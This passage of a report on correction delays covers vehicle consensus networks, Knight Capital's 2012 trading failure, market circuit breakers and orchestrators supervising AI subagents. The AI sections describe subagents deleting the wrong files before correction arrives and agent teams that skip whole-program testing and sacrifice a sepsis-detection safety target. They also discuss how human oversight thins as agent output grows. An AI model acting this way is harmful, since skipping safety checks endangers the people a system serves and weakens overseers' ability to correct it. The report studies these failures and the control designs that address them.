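f(n) is the delay, and C(n) depends only on which vehicles receive information from which others. C(n) falls as n rises because more information helps. An extra link is worth adding only if it reduces C by a larger factor than it increases the delay. The table shows this trade-off for the ring of 50, with the same correction strength on every link, a choice the researchers found to be nearly optimal. Each column is scaled so that the variance for nearest neighbours is 100.

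| Agents heard on each side | Delay constant | Delay grows as √n | Delay grows as n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 42 | 60 | 85 |
| 3 | 29 | 49 | 86 |
| 24 (practically everyone) | 16 | 80 | 392 |

Listening to everyone reduces C to about a sixth of its nearest-neighbour value, so it does worse than listening to nearest neighbours only if it makes the delay more than about six times as long. If the delay grows in proportion to n, it becomes 24 times as long, and the fully connected ring does almost four times as badly as nearest neighbours. If the delay grows with the square root of n, it becomes only 4.9 times as long, and the fully connected ring does better than nearest neighbours, although listening to three agents on each side is better still. If the delay is constant, listening to everyone is best.

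Ballotta and colleagues showed in their 2021 paper that the best n depends only on how the delay grows with n. Halving the delay for every pattern of links would halve the variance but leave the best pattern unchanged. So a slow network alone is not a reason to steer locally.

The result also holds, with exceptions, when the aim is to reach agreement quickly. In *Faster Consensus via a Sparser Controller*, Ballotta and Gupta (2023) simulated networks of 100 agents. In one network, each agent started with three neighbours. With the correction on each link optimised separately, the best range was five hops when delay grew in proportion to the number of hops, and two when it grew with the square of that number. But in a denser network where delay grew in proportion to hops, one of their three design methods worked best with almost every agent connected to every other.

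Delay can even be a reason to use measurements from further away. Ballotta and colleagues (2025) studied a process that spreads, such as heat along a rod, and gave all measurements the same delay regardless of distance. Delay made the best corrections weaker, but it also made distant measurements more important relative to nearby ones. This makes sense because heat that was some distance away when a sensor measured it may have reached the point being corrected by the time the correction takes effect.

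### Why a centre with the same information never does worse

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, seem to prove the opposite of the Padua result. They model a team of language-model agents as a network. The agents receive signals about a task, such as a shared prompt or search results, and pass messages along until the last agent chooses an action, which a loss function scores by how bad it is. They prove that the network's expected loss is never lower than that of a central decision-maker who sees all the same signals and uses them optimally.

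The network's actions depend only on the signals it receives and perhaps some random choices. The central decision-maker could carry out every agent's step itself and reach the same action, so it can always do at least as well. Messages between agents can lose information about the task but cannot add any, so an extra agent can improve on the best use of the existing signals only by bringing in a new signal, for example by running a test. Real language models do not make the best possible use of what they see, so measured results for teams may differ from this ideal.

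*A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for systems that learn from a stream of data. A decentralized system lags behind a central one by an amount that depends on the distances between its agents in the network. Waiting doesn't close the gap, because the central system keeps learning.

In both comparisons, the centre gets its information without delay, so they don't contradict the Padua result. When delay grows in proportion to n, an agent that listens to everyone knows all the positions as they were 24 time units ago. An agent that listens only to its nearest neighbours knows three positions, including its own, as they were one unit ago. Because the two agents have different information, the theorem doesn't determine which should do better. When the delay is the same for every communication pattern, the agent that listens to everyone has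 all the information the other has and more. The fully connected ring then performs better, which is consistent with the theorem.

Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, calculate how old a complete view can get before a fresh local one is better. Their simplest example has two sensors. Suppose these measure how far two trucks have drifted from their assigned places, and the task is to estimate the average of the two drifts. The drifts are independent and typically 10 metres.

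One fresh reading leaves the other truck's half of the average unknown, so the mean squared error is 10²/4 = 25. Two readings of age τ give the old average exactly, but it loses value as the trucks drift. If the best prediction shrinks by a factor of e^(−τ/T), where T measures how long a reading stays useful, the error is 50 × (1 − e^(−2τ/T)). The single fresh reading wins when

τ > (T/2) · ln 2 ≈ 0.35 T

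If readings stay useful for about a minute, a central controller with data on both drifts does worse than a truck using only its own sensor once the controller's data are 21 seconds old.

More generally, let η be the loss when each agent has only fresh local information, as a fraction of the loss with no information. The threshold delay is (T/2) · ln(1/(1 − η)). If local information removes 90% of the loss, the central view becomes worse once its delay exceeds 0.05 T. If local information removes 10%, the central view stays better up to a delay of 1.15 T. The more a decision depends on what happens elsewhere, the longer the delay at which a complete view is still better.

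An agent can often use both its fresh local view and the older, wider one. Moeller and Krishnamachari compare views in which all readings have the same age, but they point out that adding old remote data to fresh local data can't hurt an agent that makes the best use of both, since it can ignore the old data. The Padua model excludes this combination because it gives every position measurement the same delay. *Safe Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Minimal Communication* (2025) allows it, with a separate delay for each pair of agents. A truck could keep its own radar reading and add the centre's older overview of the convoy, which would usually be better than sending the reading away and waiting for a command.

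### What the models leave out

These models measure a controller's average performance, but a single error can cause a collision. In the example with a one-second delay, the system was stable, yet the gap became 5 metres too short before it settled. With a target gap of 4 metres, the trucks would have collided about a second and a half after the correction began. The Padua models also assume that the delay is constant and that no messages get lost. If the link breaks, the delay has no limit and the strongest safe correction falls to zero.

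These models assume that all agents have the same goal, and leaving out differing goals is their most serious omission for AI agents. The Padua agents all minimise the same disagreement, and Ao and colleagues score the whole network with a single loss function. Moeller and Krishnamachari say that they set conflicts of interest aside, and they cite economists who have studied such conflicts, including Dessein on delegation as an alternative to communication.

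A difference in goals can cancel the advantage of fresh information. Suppose the truck with the fresh reading is set to run ahead of schedule and shifts its estimate by 5 metres to do so. The shift adds 5² = 25 to its mean squared error, raising it from 25 to 50. The delayed centre's error approaches 50 as its data get older but never reaches it, so the centre has the lower error at any delay.

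## Automated trading: limits that act faster than people

When a faulty trading program sends orders, exchanges carry them out within milliseconds, so most of the damage may be done before anyone reads the first report. The firm can't compensate for the delay by making gentler corrections, as a truck's controller can when its measurements arrive late. Regulators have investigated the worst of these failures in unusual detail. The programs in the two best-known cases were conventional software that followed fixed rules, not language-model agents.

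### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. On the morning of August 1, 2012, one of its programs made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against Knight.

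The program was a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had once done part of this work, with a counter that stopped it when the customer had all the shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete. Knight never tested whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

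In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order that switches on a function. Technicians copied the new code to the router's servers in stages, but one technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

The same flag now started the new function on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth, which kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information.

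The servers behaved differently because their copies of the code differed, even though no link had broken and the flags arrived on time. Nobody could have detected that difference from the permission list in Toronto and Sydney. Two AI agents with identical orders could also behave differently if one ran an older version of its instructions.

Knight had a chance to catch the error before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

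Soon after the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large position came from. Knight's main risk monitor sent no alerts and didn't display the limits it was supposed to help enforce. In heavy trading, it also fell behind and showed wrong figures.

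Technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This left all eight servers running the faulty version, so incoming orders with the flag started Power Peg on the other seven too.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. At that rate, disconnecting the router after 14 seconds, the loop time assumed earlier for the PocketOS deletion, would have limited the loss to about $2.4 million. Signal travel time hardly mattered. Mismatched copies of the code started the failure, but the loss grew so large because people spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand the problem. They could have disconnected the router without understanding it, but the SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do so.

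An automatic limit would have been faster still. The account had a position limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. If these positions grew at a steady pace, the account passed its limit within the first second.

Knight had an automatic check on the price of each order, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. It might not have helped much even if it had covered them, since it would have passed any order at a normal price. The main problem was the number of orders, which only a check on their total could have caught.

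### Five seconds on May 6, 2010

Two years earlier, an automatic control had stopped trading in the E-mini before people could have decided to. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the day in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

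At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and forth with each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, the E-mini fell by more than 5%.

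At that moment, software at the Chicago exchange CME paused trading in the contract for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, this software is meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* cites CFTC staff data showing that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal.

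The rebound is weaker evidence that the pause worked than it looks, because the pause came exactly at the day's low, and prices rise after the day's low by definition. The end of the fall is stronger evidence, since prices had been falling for several minutes and stopped in the same second the pause began. But this is one event, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues emphasise in *The Flash Crash* that longer-term investors eventually bought and pushed prices back up.

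The two explanations are compatible, because the pause may have given such buyers a chance to buy. It probably worked by letting buy orders collect while nobody could sell. It can hardly have worked by giving people time to think, since people in the web-browser tests took, on average, more than twice the length of the pause to step in.

The pause also did not protect individual stocks, which hit their worst prices afterwards. Many firms had programs that stopped trading automatically when prices moved too fast, which protected each firm but together left the market with few buyers. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% away from those moments earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which undid that part of the harm.

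Delayed quotes added to the confusion. ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) reports that the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more for over five minutes from 2:44 p.m. When the E-mini resumed trading, anyone relying on those quotes still saw prices from before the pause. The regulators' staff did not consider these delays the main cause of the crash.

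### Controls that need no one in the moment

Markets now have several layers of automatic limits. People set the thresholds in advance, and software applies them.

| Control | Trigger | Where it acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | An order exceeds a credit or capital limit, or looks like an error | The broker's systems, before the order leaves | Blocks the order |
| Price band | An order would trade too far from the stock's recent average price | Stock exchanges and other trading venues | Prevents the trade, and pauses the stock if its price stays at the edge |
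| Futures pause | Stop-loss orders threaten to set off a chain of sales | The futures exchange | Stops trades for a few seconds |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All US stock and stock-option exchanges | Stops trading for 15 minutes, or for the day at 20% |
| Kill switch | A person's decision or a preset limit | The trading firm, its broker or an exchange | Cancels open orders and blocks new ones |

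The first limit on an order is the pre-trade check, which US brokers have had to apply since 2011 under Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A check on each order before it is sent can stop this without anyone having to notice the fault.

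Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, partly because skipping the broker's systems saved time. The rule ended unchecked access and, with narrow exceptions, gave the broker exclusive authority over the controls, so the trading program cannot waive its own limits.

However, the rule can't stop bad orders unless firms build effective controls. Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight for over a year when its router failed. Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied, but the review hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle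 the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

Price bands were a response to the 2010 crash. In June of that year, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. In 2012 it approved a replacement plan that prevents extreme trades rather than responding after they happen. The plan originally allowed most large stocks to trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If quotes stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock paused for five minutes.

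These limits protect the market more than the firm that made the mistake. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by accident, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%. In many others the price moved less, so a price limit might not have stopped Knight from losing more money on them.

A kill switch, the bluntest control, is only as fast as whatever triggers it. If a person has to press it, the full loop time applies. Knight had automatic shutdowns that stopped some strategies in one of its trading groups when their losses passed a limit, but it had no similar control for the router. Stopping a trading program is simpler than stopping a car in traffic, but it leaves the firm holding whatever the program has bought. Withdrawing an AI agent's software permissions can similarly leave tasks unfinished.

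### Can a halt make selling worse?

Investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, because they could not sell during it if bad news arrived. As the market nears the threshold, this selling pushes prices closer to it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, by Vereckey, describes a model of the effect by Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and co-authors. In E-mini data from 2013 to 2020, the researchers found that price swings grew at an accelerating pace as the market approached a halt.

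China may have seen an extreme case in January 2016, when it introduced a market-wide trading halt triggered by a fall of only 5%. The halt took effect on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. Chen argues that a threshold has to be wide compared with the market's normal swings, which are larger in China than in the US.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from March 2020, when the arrival of Covid-19 triggered the US market-wide halt four times. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times and prices:

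| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | Recovered to 5.5% down, then fell again | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | Recovered somewhat, then fell again | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | Opened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then recovered | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders tended to hold back just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect. Both groups have an interest in the answer, since exchanges run the halts and the federation represents exchanges. Chen saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working in March 2020 and thinks it would probably have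 been fine without the halts.

The closing prices don't settle the dispute. On three of the four days the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt, but investors had good reason to sell during a pandemic regardless of the halt. Chen's data have a similar weakness, because markets tend to swing more when they fall, whether or not a halt is near. The magnet effect seems plausible for a tight threshold like China's, but its size under the US rules is uncertain.

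The timing of the March 16 halt is also hard to defend, because it began one second after the opening, before most stocks in the index had completed their opening auctions. The working group still recommended keeping halts near the opening, after reviewing how well the auctions had worked.

Chen suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on the price level alone. The five-second pause of 2010 came closer to this because it responded to an imminent chain of automatic sales. Such a trigger is harder to design but less likely to stop a market that is merely reacting to bad news.

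### Rules for AI traders

Regulators have so far kept this design for AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which also covers AI, still gives pre-trade controls a central place. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the briefing is not binding, but that firms should expect supervisors to follow it. Involving a person doesn't exempt a firm, because trading generally counts as algorithmic if a program sets even one parameter of an order, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*.

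The Bank of England is considering kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that having a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers 2026).

A market-wide limit matters more for AI agents if they tend to act alike. A pre-trade check examines the order, so it works the same way whether a fixed rule or a language model produced it. But if agents at a hundred firms all decide to sell at once, each can stay within its own broker's limits while the market collapses. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is running simulations of such herding. According to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), Jonathan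 Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

US futures regulators are at an earlier stage. The CFTC scheduled a forum for October 28, 2026 on whether and how its rules apply to autonomous agents. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) describes the agenda items as topics for discussion, not proposals. Regulators may have some time, since the human traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue.

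## AI agents directing subagents in a data centre

If the orchestrator in Toronto moved into the same building as its subagent in Sydney, a signal between them would take about a microsecond instead of 76 milliseconds. But the subagent could still delete the wrong files for minutes before a correction took effect, because some orchestrators don't look at a subagent's work until it has finished, and the others need seconds to read a report and write an answer.

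### Briefing, waiting and merging

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a post from June 2025, describes a product that answers research questions by searching the web. A user might ask it for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The lead agent, or orchestrator, first writes a plan and saves it outside its own conversation, because the system cuts off conversations that grow past 200,000 tokens (units of text, mostly a little shorter than a word) and the plan could be lost.

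The lead agent then decides how many subagents to start. Early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple question, so the engineers put rules of thumb in the prompt. Finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison may need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten subagents.

Each subagent receives a written brief with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task. When the lead agent wrote only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Subagents in this design get no further instructions, so the lead agent cannot clarify a vague brief after sending it.

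The subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent waits until the whole batch has finished, combines the findings and decides whether more research is needed. If so, it starts another batch. Otherwise it passes everything to a separate agent that adds the citations.

Anthropic acknowledged that while its system waits for a batch of subagents to finish, "the lead agent can't steer subagents", the subagents can't coordinate with each other, and one slow search can hold up the whole system. A correction therefore has to wait until the batch finishes, no matter how close together the machines are.

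That is acceptable for research because a search on the wrong topic changes nothing outside the system. The time to harm is practically unlimited, and the lead agent can send a better brief in the next batch. The same design would be a poor choice for deleting customer records. On Anthropic's own research test, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent, though such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic considered the design less suitable for most coding, which has fewer parts that agents can work on separately.

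### Steering in mid-task

By 2026, coding products could let an orchestrator keep working while a subagent ran. According to Huang, who writes a newsletter on AI agents, Claude Code can either block the orchestrator until the subagent finishes or run the subagent in the background. Named agents can also receive messages. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes an experimental feature called agent teams, in which agents share a task list, message each other directly and lock files so that two of them don't edit the same one.

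Sending a message only helps if the orchestrator knows that something is wrong. Osmani also describes a layered arrangement in which the top agent gives a feature to a second agent, which splits the work among its own subagents, and the top agent never sees how the work is split. This is partly deliberate. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that a subagent is valuable mainly because it keeps detail out of the orchestrator's context, the text a model can take into account at once. But the orchestrator can't spot mistakes in detail it never reads.

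Experimental systems handle delays in correcting subagents in different ways. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), a lead agent reads all the findings after each round of work and sends short messages before the next, so a correction waits for one round at most. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a subagent pauses and asks for help if its task is ambiguous or it lacks a tool, and the orchestrator either changes its instructions and tools or ends its run. This removes the delay in noticing a problem, but only if the subagent recognises the problem, and a subagent that is deleting the wrong files may be confident that they are the right ones.

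Other designs rely less on messages. The system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives each subagent its own step limit, and a subagent that explores the code has no tool for changing it. Early versions gave subagents the same tools as the main agent. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) tests how well models manage subagents, including whether the main agent grants them only the tools and folders that a task needs.

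An orchestrator that keeps working also has to deal with reports that arrive after the situation has changed. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 200 tasks. In one, the main agent has negotiated a purchase and saved an agreement at $42 when a subagent's report of an older offer arrives. The main agent should leave the agreement alone. In another, a subagent reports that all tests pass, but a second subagent then changes the code, so the main agent has to have the tests run again without being told to.

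Nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100 for handling such reports. On average, they completed 26.0% of the tasks when reports arrived one at a time and 29.7% when all arrived together at the end, and every agent did worse with separate arrivals. Three agents also tried rebuilding their plans after every report, which raised their handling scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. Zeng and colleagues held reports back until the main agent had done the work they might affect, so these results don't show how often such trouble occurs in ordinary use. They do suggest that orchestrators lose a little reliability in exchange for the chance to step in early.

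### Why corrections wait

Four different delays can hold up a correction inside a data centre:

| Delay | Typical length | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Microseconds to about a millisecond | Distance and switching equipment |
| Model response | Seconds to minutes | How much the model has to read and write |
| Tool call | Milliseconds to read a file, minutes or hours to run a large set of tests | The task |
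| Human review | 14 to 24 seconds for someone already working with the agent, hours for someone asleep | Attention and understanding |

The range for model responses comes from Khan (2026), *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. The shorter human times are the averages from the web-browser tests. The network and tool figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

A message can also wait after it arrives. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used software called magelab to run teams of agents. In magelab, messages to an agent go into a queue, and the agent takes the next one only after the model ends its turn, which may include many tool calls. An order to stop a task would therefore wait in the queue while the agent continued the task.

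Suppose a subagent takes five seconds per action and ten actions per turn, which is roughly in line with Anthropic's figures for Claude Code. The orchestrator needs ten seconds to read a report and write a correction. If the subagent reports a wrong action immediately and the correction arrives at a random point in a turn, the average loop times are:

| When the subagent reads messages | Orchestrator's response | Average wait in the queue | Loop time |
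|---|---|---|---|
| After each action | 10 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| After each turn | 10 seconds | 25 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Never during the task | None | Until the task ends | No correction |

The network adds a few milliseconds of delay at most. A model takes at least several seconds to respond, and the rest of the delay depends on how often the software lets agents read their messages, which a designer can easily change. Even the fastest arrangement in the table would have been too slow to stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Cancelling the subagent outright can be faster, because conventional software can do that without waiting for a model to read anything.

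### A booking for the wrong week

The time a model spends writing also makes its information old. Khan constructs an example from a travel-booking system in which several agents share a record of a trip. With some invented times added, it goes like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The flight agent reads the trip date, 14 June, and starts drafting a reservation |
| 3 seconds | The user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the shared record updates at once |
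| 8 seconds | The flight agent finishes its draft and books a flight for 14 June |

No messages were lost, and the shared record was correct throughout. The flight agent's copy of the date was five seconds old because the model took that long to finish writing after the change. In the CAL theorem's terms, the network contributed almost nothing to the inconsistency.

One way databases have long prevented this is by locking the record, so that nobody can change the date while the flight agent is using it. Users don't notice a lock that lasts a few milliseconds, but here the user would have to wait for the model to finish. In Khan's tests, locking raised costs by up to 1.6 times with OpenAI's GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

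The other way is to let all the agents keep working and check for changes at the end. Before the booking goes out, a program compares the date the agent read with the date now in the record. If they differ, it blocks the booking and the agent starts again. This used about the same resources as having no protection, apart from roughly 8% more tokens in one comparison. The check is quick because the record is in the same data centre, so the main loss is the discarded draft.

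How often agents act on outdated data depends on the task. In three kinds of task, GPT-4o agents did so in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions, but Khan designed the first and last kinds to give low and high rates. Khan also reproduced a related fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, where one update could silently overwrite another.

A final check before booking can't help if the user changes the date just afterwards. The airline may refuse a refund, and a payment or email that has already gone out may also be impossible to reverse. A designer could add a short delay before such actions take effect, much like Railway's 48 hours for deleted data.

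### Planning the work in advance

An orchestrator has less to correct if it divides the work well at the start. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. It gave teams of one to five agents three programming jobs: a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data and a program that draws images. All agents in a team ran the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2).

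Each job had 20 subtasks, and each subtask was a single function with tests ready to run. The researchers varied how many subtasks depended on earlier ones. Dependencies limit what extra agents can achieve, by a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on s agents, the job can finish at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as with one agent. For a team of five, this gives:

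| Structure of the job | Subtasks in one chain | Independent subtasks | p | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In the first experiment, a program assigned every subtask before the run and gave each chain of dependent subtasks to a single agent. In the second, the agents chose their own subtasks and sent each other messages about who would do what. The medians across all runs were:

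| Measure | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra time for the slowest agent in a round, compared with the average | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speed of 0.88 means the typical self-organised team took about 14% longer than one agent working alone. Its members edited the same files at the same time, rewrote each other's work and started on functions that depended on others not yet written. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same subtask in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. Team members also sent many messages, and one Claude agent announced in 13 consecutive rounds that it was still blocked.

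Letting agents choose their own work did reduce the time they spent waiting for slow agents. A fast agent could take any remaining subtask, whereas under a fixed assignment it had to wait for the others to finish. Waits were longest where subtasks depended on each other. When the program assigned the work, the median wait was 3.91 seconds in mixed jobs and 1.73 seconds in highly parallel ones. Letting agents choose saved about a second per round, but this did not make up for the conflicts.

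The comparison may even overstate how well the self-organised teams performed, because the researchers repeated runs that hit a limit on the number of rounds, and only self-organised teams needed repeats, 91 in all. However, the program that assigned the work knew every dependency beforehand, which an orchestrator on a real project rarely does.

"Centralized" in this study means that the program assigned the work in advance, and nobody monitored and redirected the agents as they worked. The results are good evidence for planning, but they don't show whether an orchestrator that intervenes during the work does better than one that only writes the plan. Delay hardly affects assignment in advance, because it needs no later messages.

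Even a good plan does little to speed up work that has to happen in order. On highly serial jobs, teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, and finished only 1.13 times as fast. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), which similarly found that teams tend to help when a task splits into independent parts, but that communication and coordination errors can make a team perform worse than one agent when the steps depend on each other.

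Anthropic had sixteen agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, every agent at first had the same task, which was to make the Linux operating system start. They all hit the same bug, and their fixes conflicted. Progress resumed after the engineers changed the test so that each agent worked on different files.

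### Someone has to check the whole

Dividing the work creates another problem, because each agent may do its part correctly while none checks the whole result. Srinivasan and colleagues studied this with a team of nine agents, all running the same Claude model. A project manager divided the job, and eight coders each wrote one part.

In one task, the team built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for the program to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445, even if the program never treated a healthy patient. The agents therefore had to decide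 whether to miss more cases than the target allowed or exceed the budget.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, where a news recommender had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A test of a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave.

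Much of the sepsis gap came from what social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group are less likely to act because each can leave it to the others. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the combined program and, when they found a danger, less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs accounted for 84% of the gap. The single agents used the same model, so the teams didn't lack ability. This fits the earlier result that one decision-maker with all the information can do at least as well as a team.

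Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. These are the average gains in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team:

| Change to the team | Gain |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 13 points, not statistically significant |
| Safety document that the manager writes before dividing the work | 15 points |
| One coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file | 26 points |
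| Safety document and safety lead together | 32 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

The combination was the most reliable in both programming tasks, although with it Opus 4.6 still fell eight points short of a single agent on the recommender. The safety lead helped mainly by getting an agent to test and repair the whole program. The document barely changed how often that happened, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious in its own part. Having coders review each other's code did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

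Another variant required coders to report any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. This did not close the sepsis gap either. A coder can only report a danger it has noticed, and one that tests only its own part may never notice it. The safety lead was assigned to look for dangers and could act on them without asking. The experiment didn't measure delay, so the safety lead's advantage may have come more from looking for dangers than from acting quickly, but an agent with that authority would also be less affected by a slow manager.

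These results cover only Claude models, and the tasks forced teams to choose between incompatible goals. Still, naming a safety lead takes little effort, and it puts the check inside the team, where it can run as fast as the agents do.

### When people are the slowest link

A person who supervises the orchestrator has to keep up with the work of all its subagents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent produced an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at a normal speed of 240 words a minute. Most turns are far shorter than that. Five agents working at once would produce 50 minutes of reading per turn.

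Users mostly deal with this by supervising the plan and leaving the details to the agent. They made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took more than twice as many actions per prompt for users who knew the subject well as for novices, so the users best able to judge its work also had more of it to check.

Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, compares the human supervisor to a single processor that all the work has to pass through. By Amdahl's law, if human review makes up a fifth of a job, even an unlimited number of agents can make the job at most five times as fast. Anyone who wants more speed than that has to review less, so oversight can shrink without anybody deciding to give it up.

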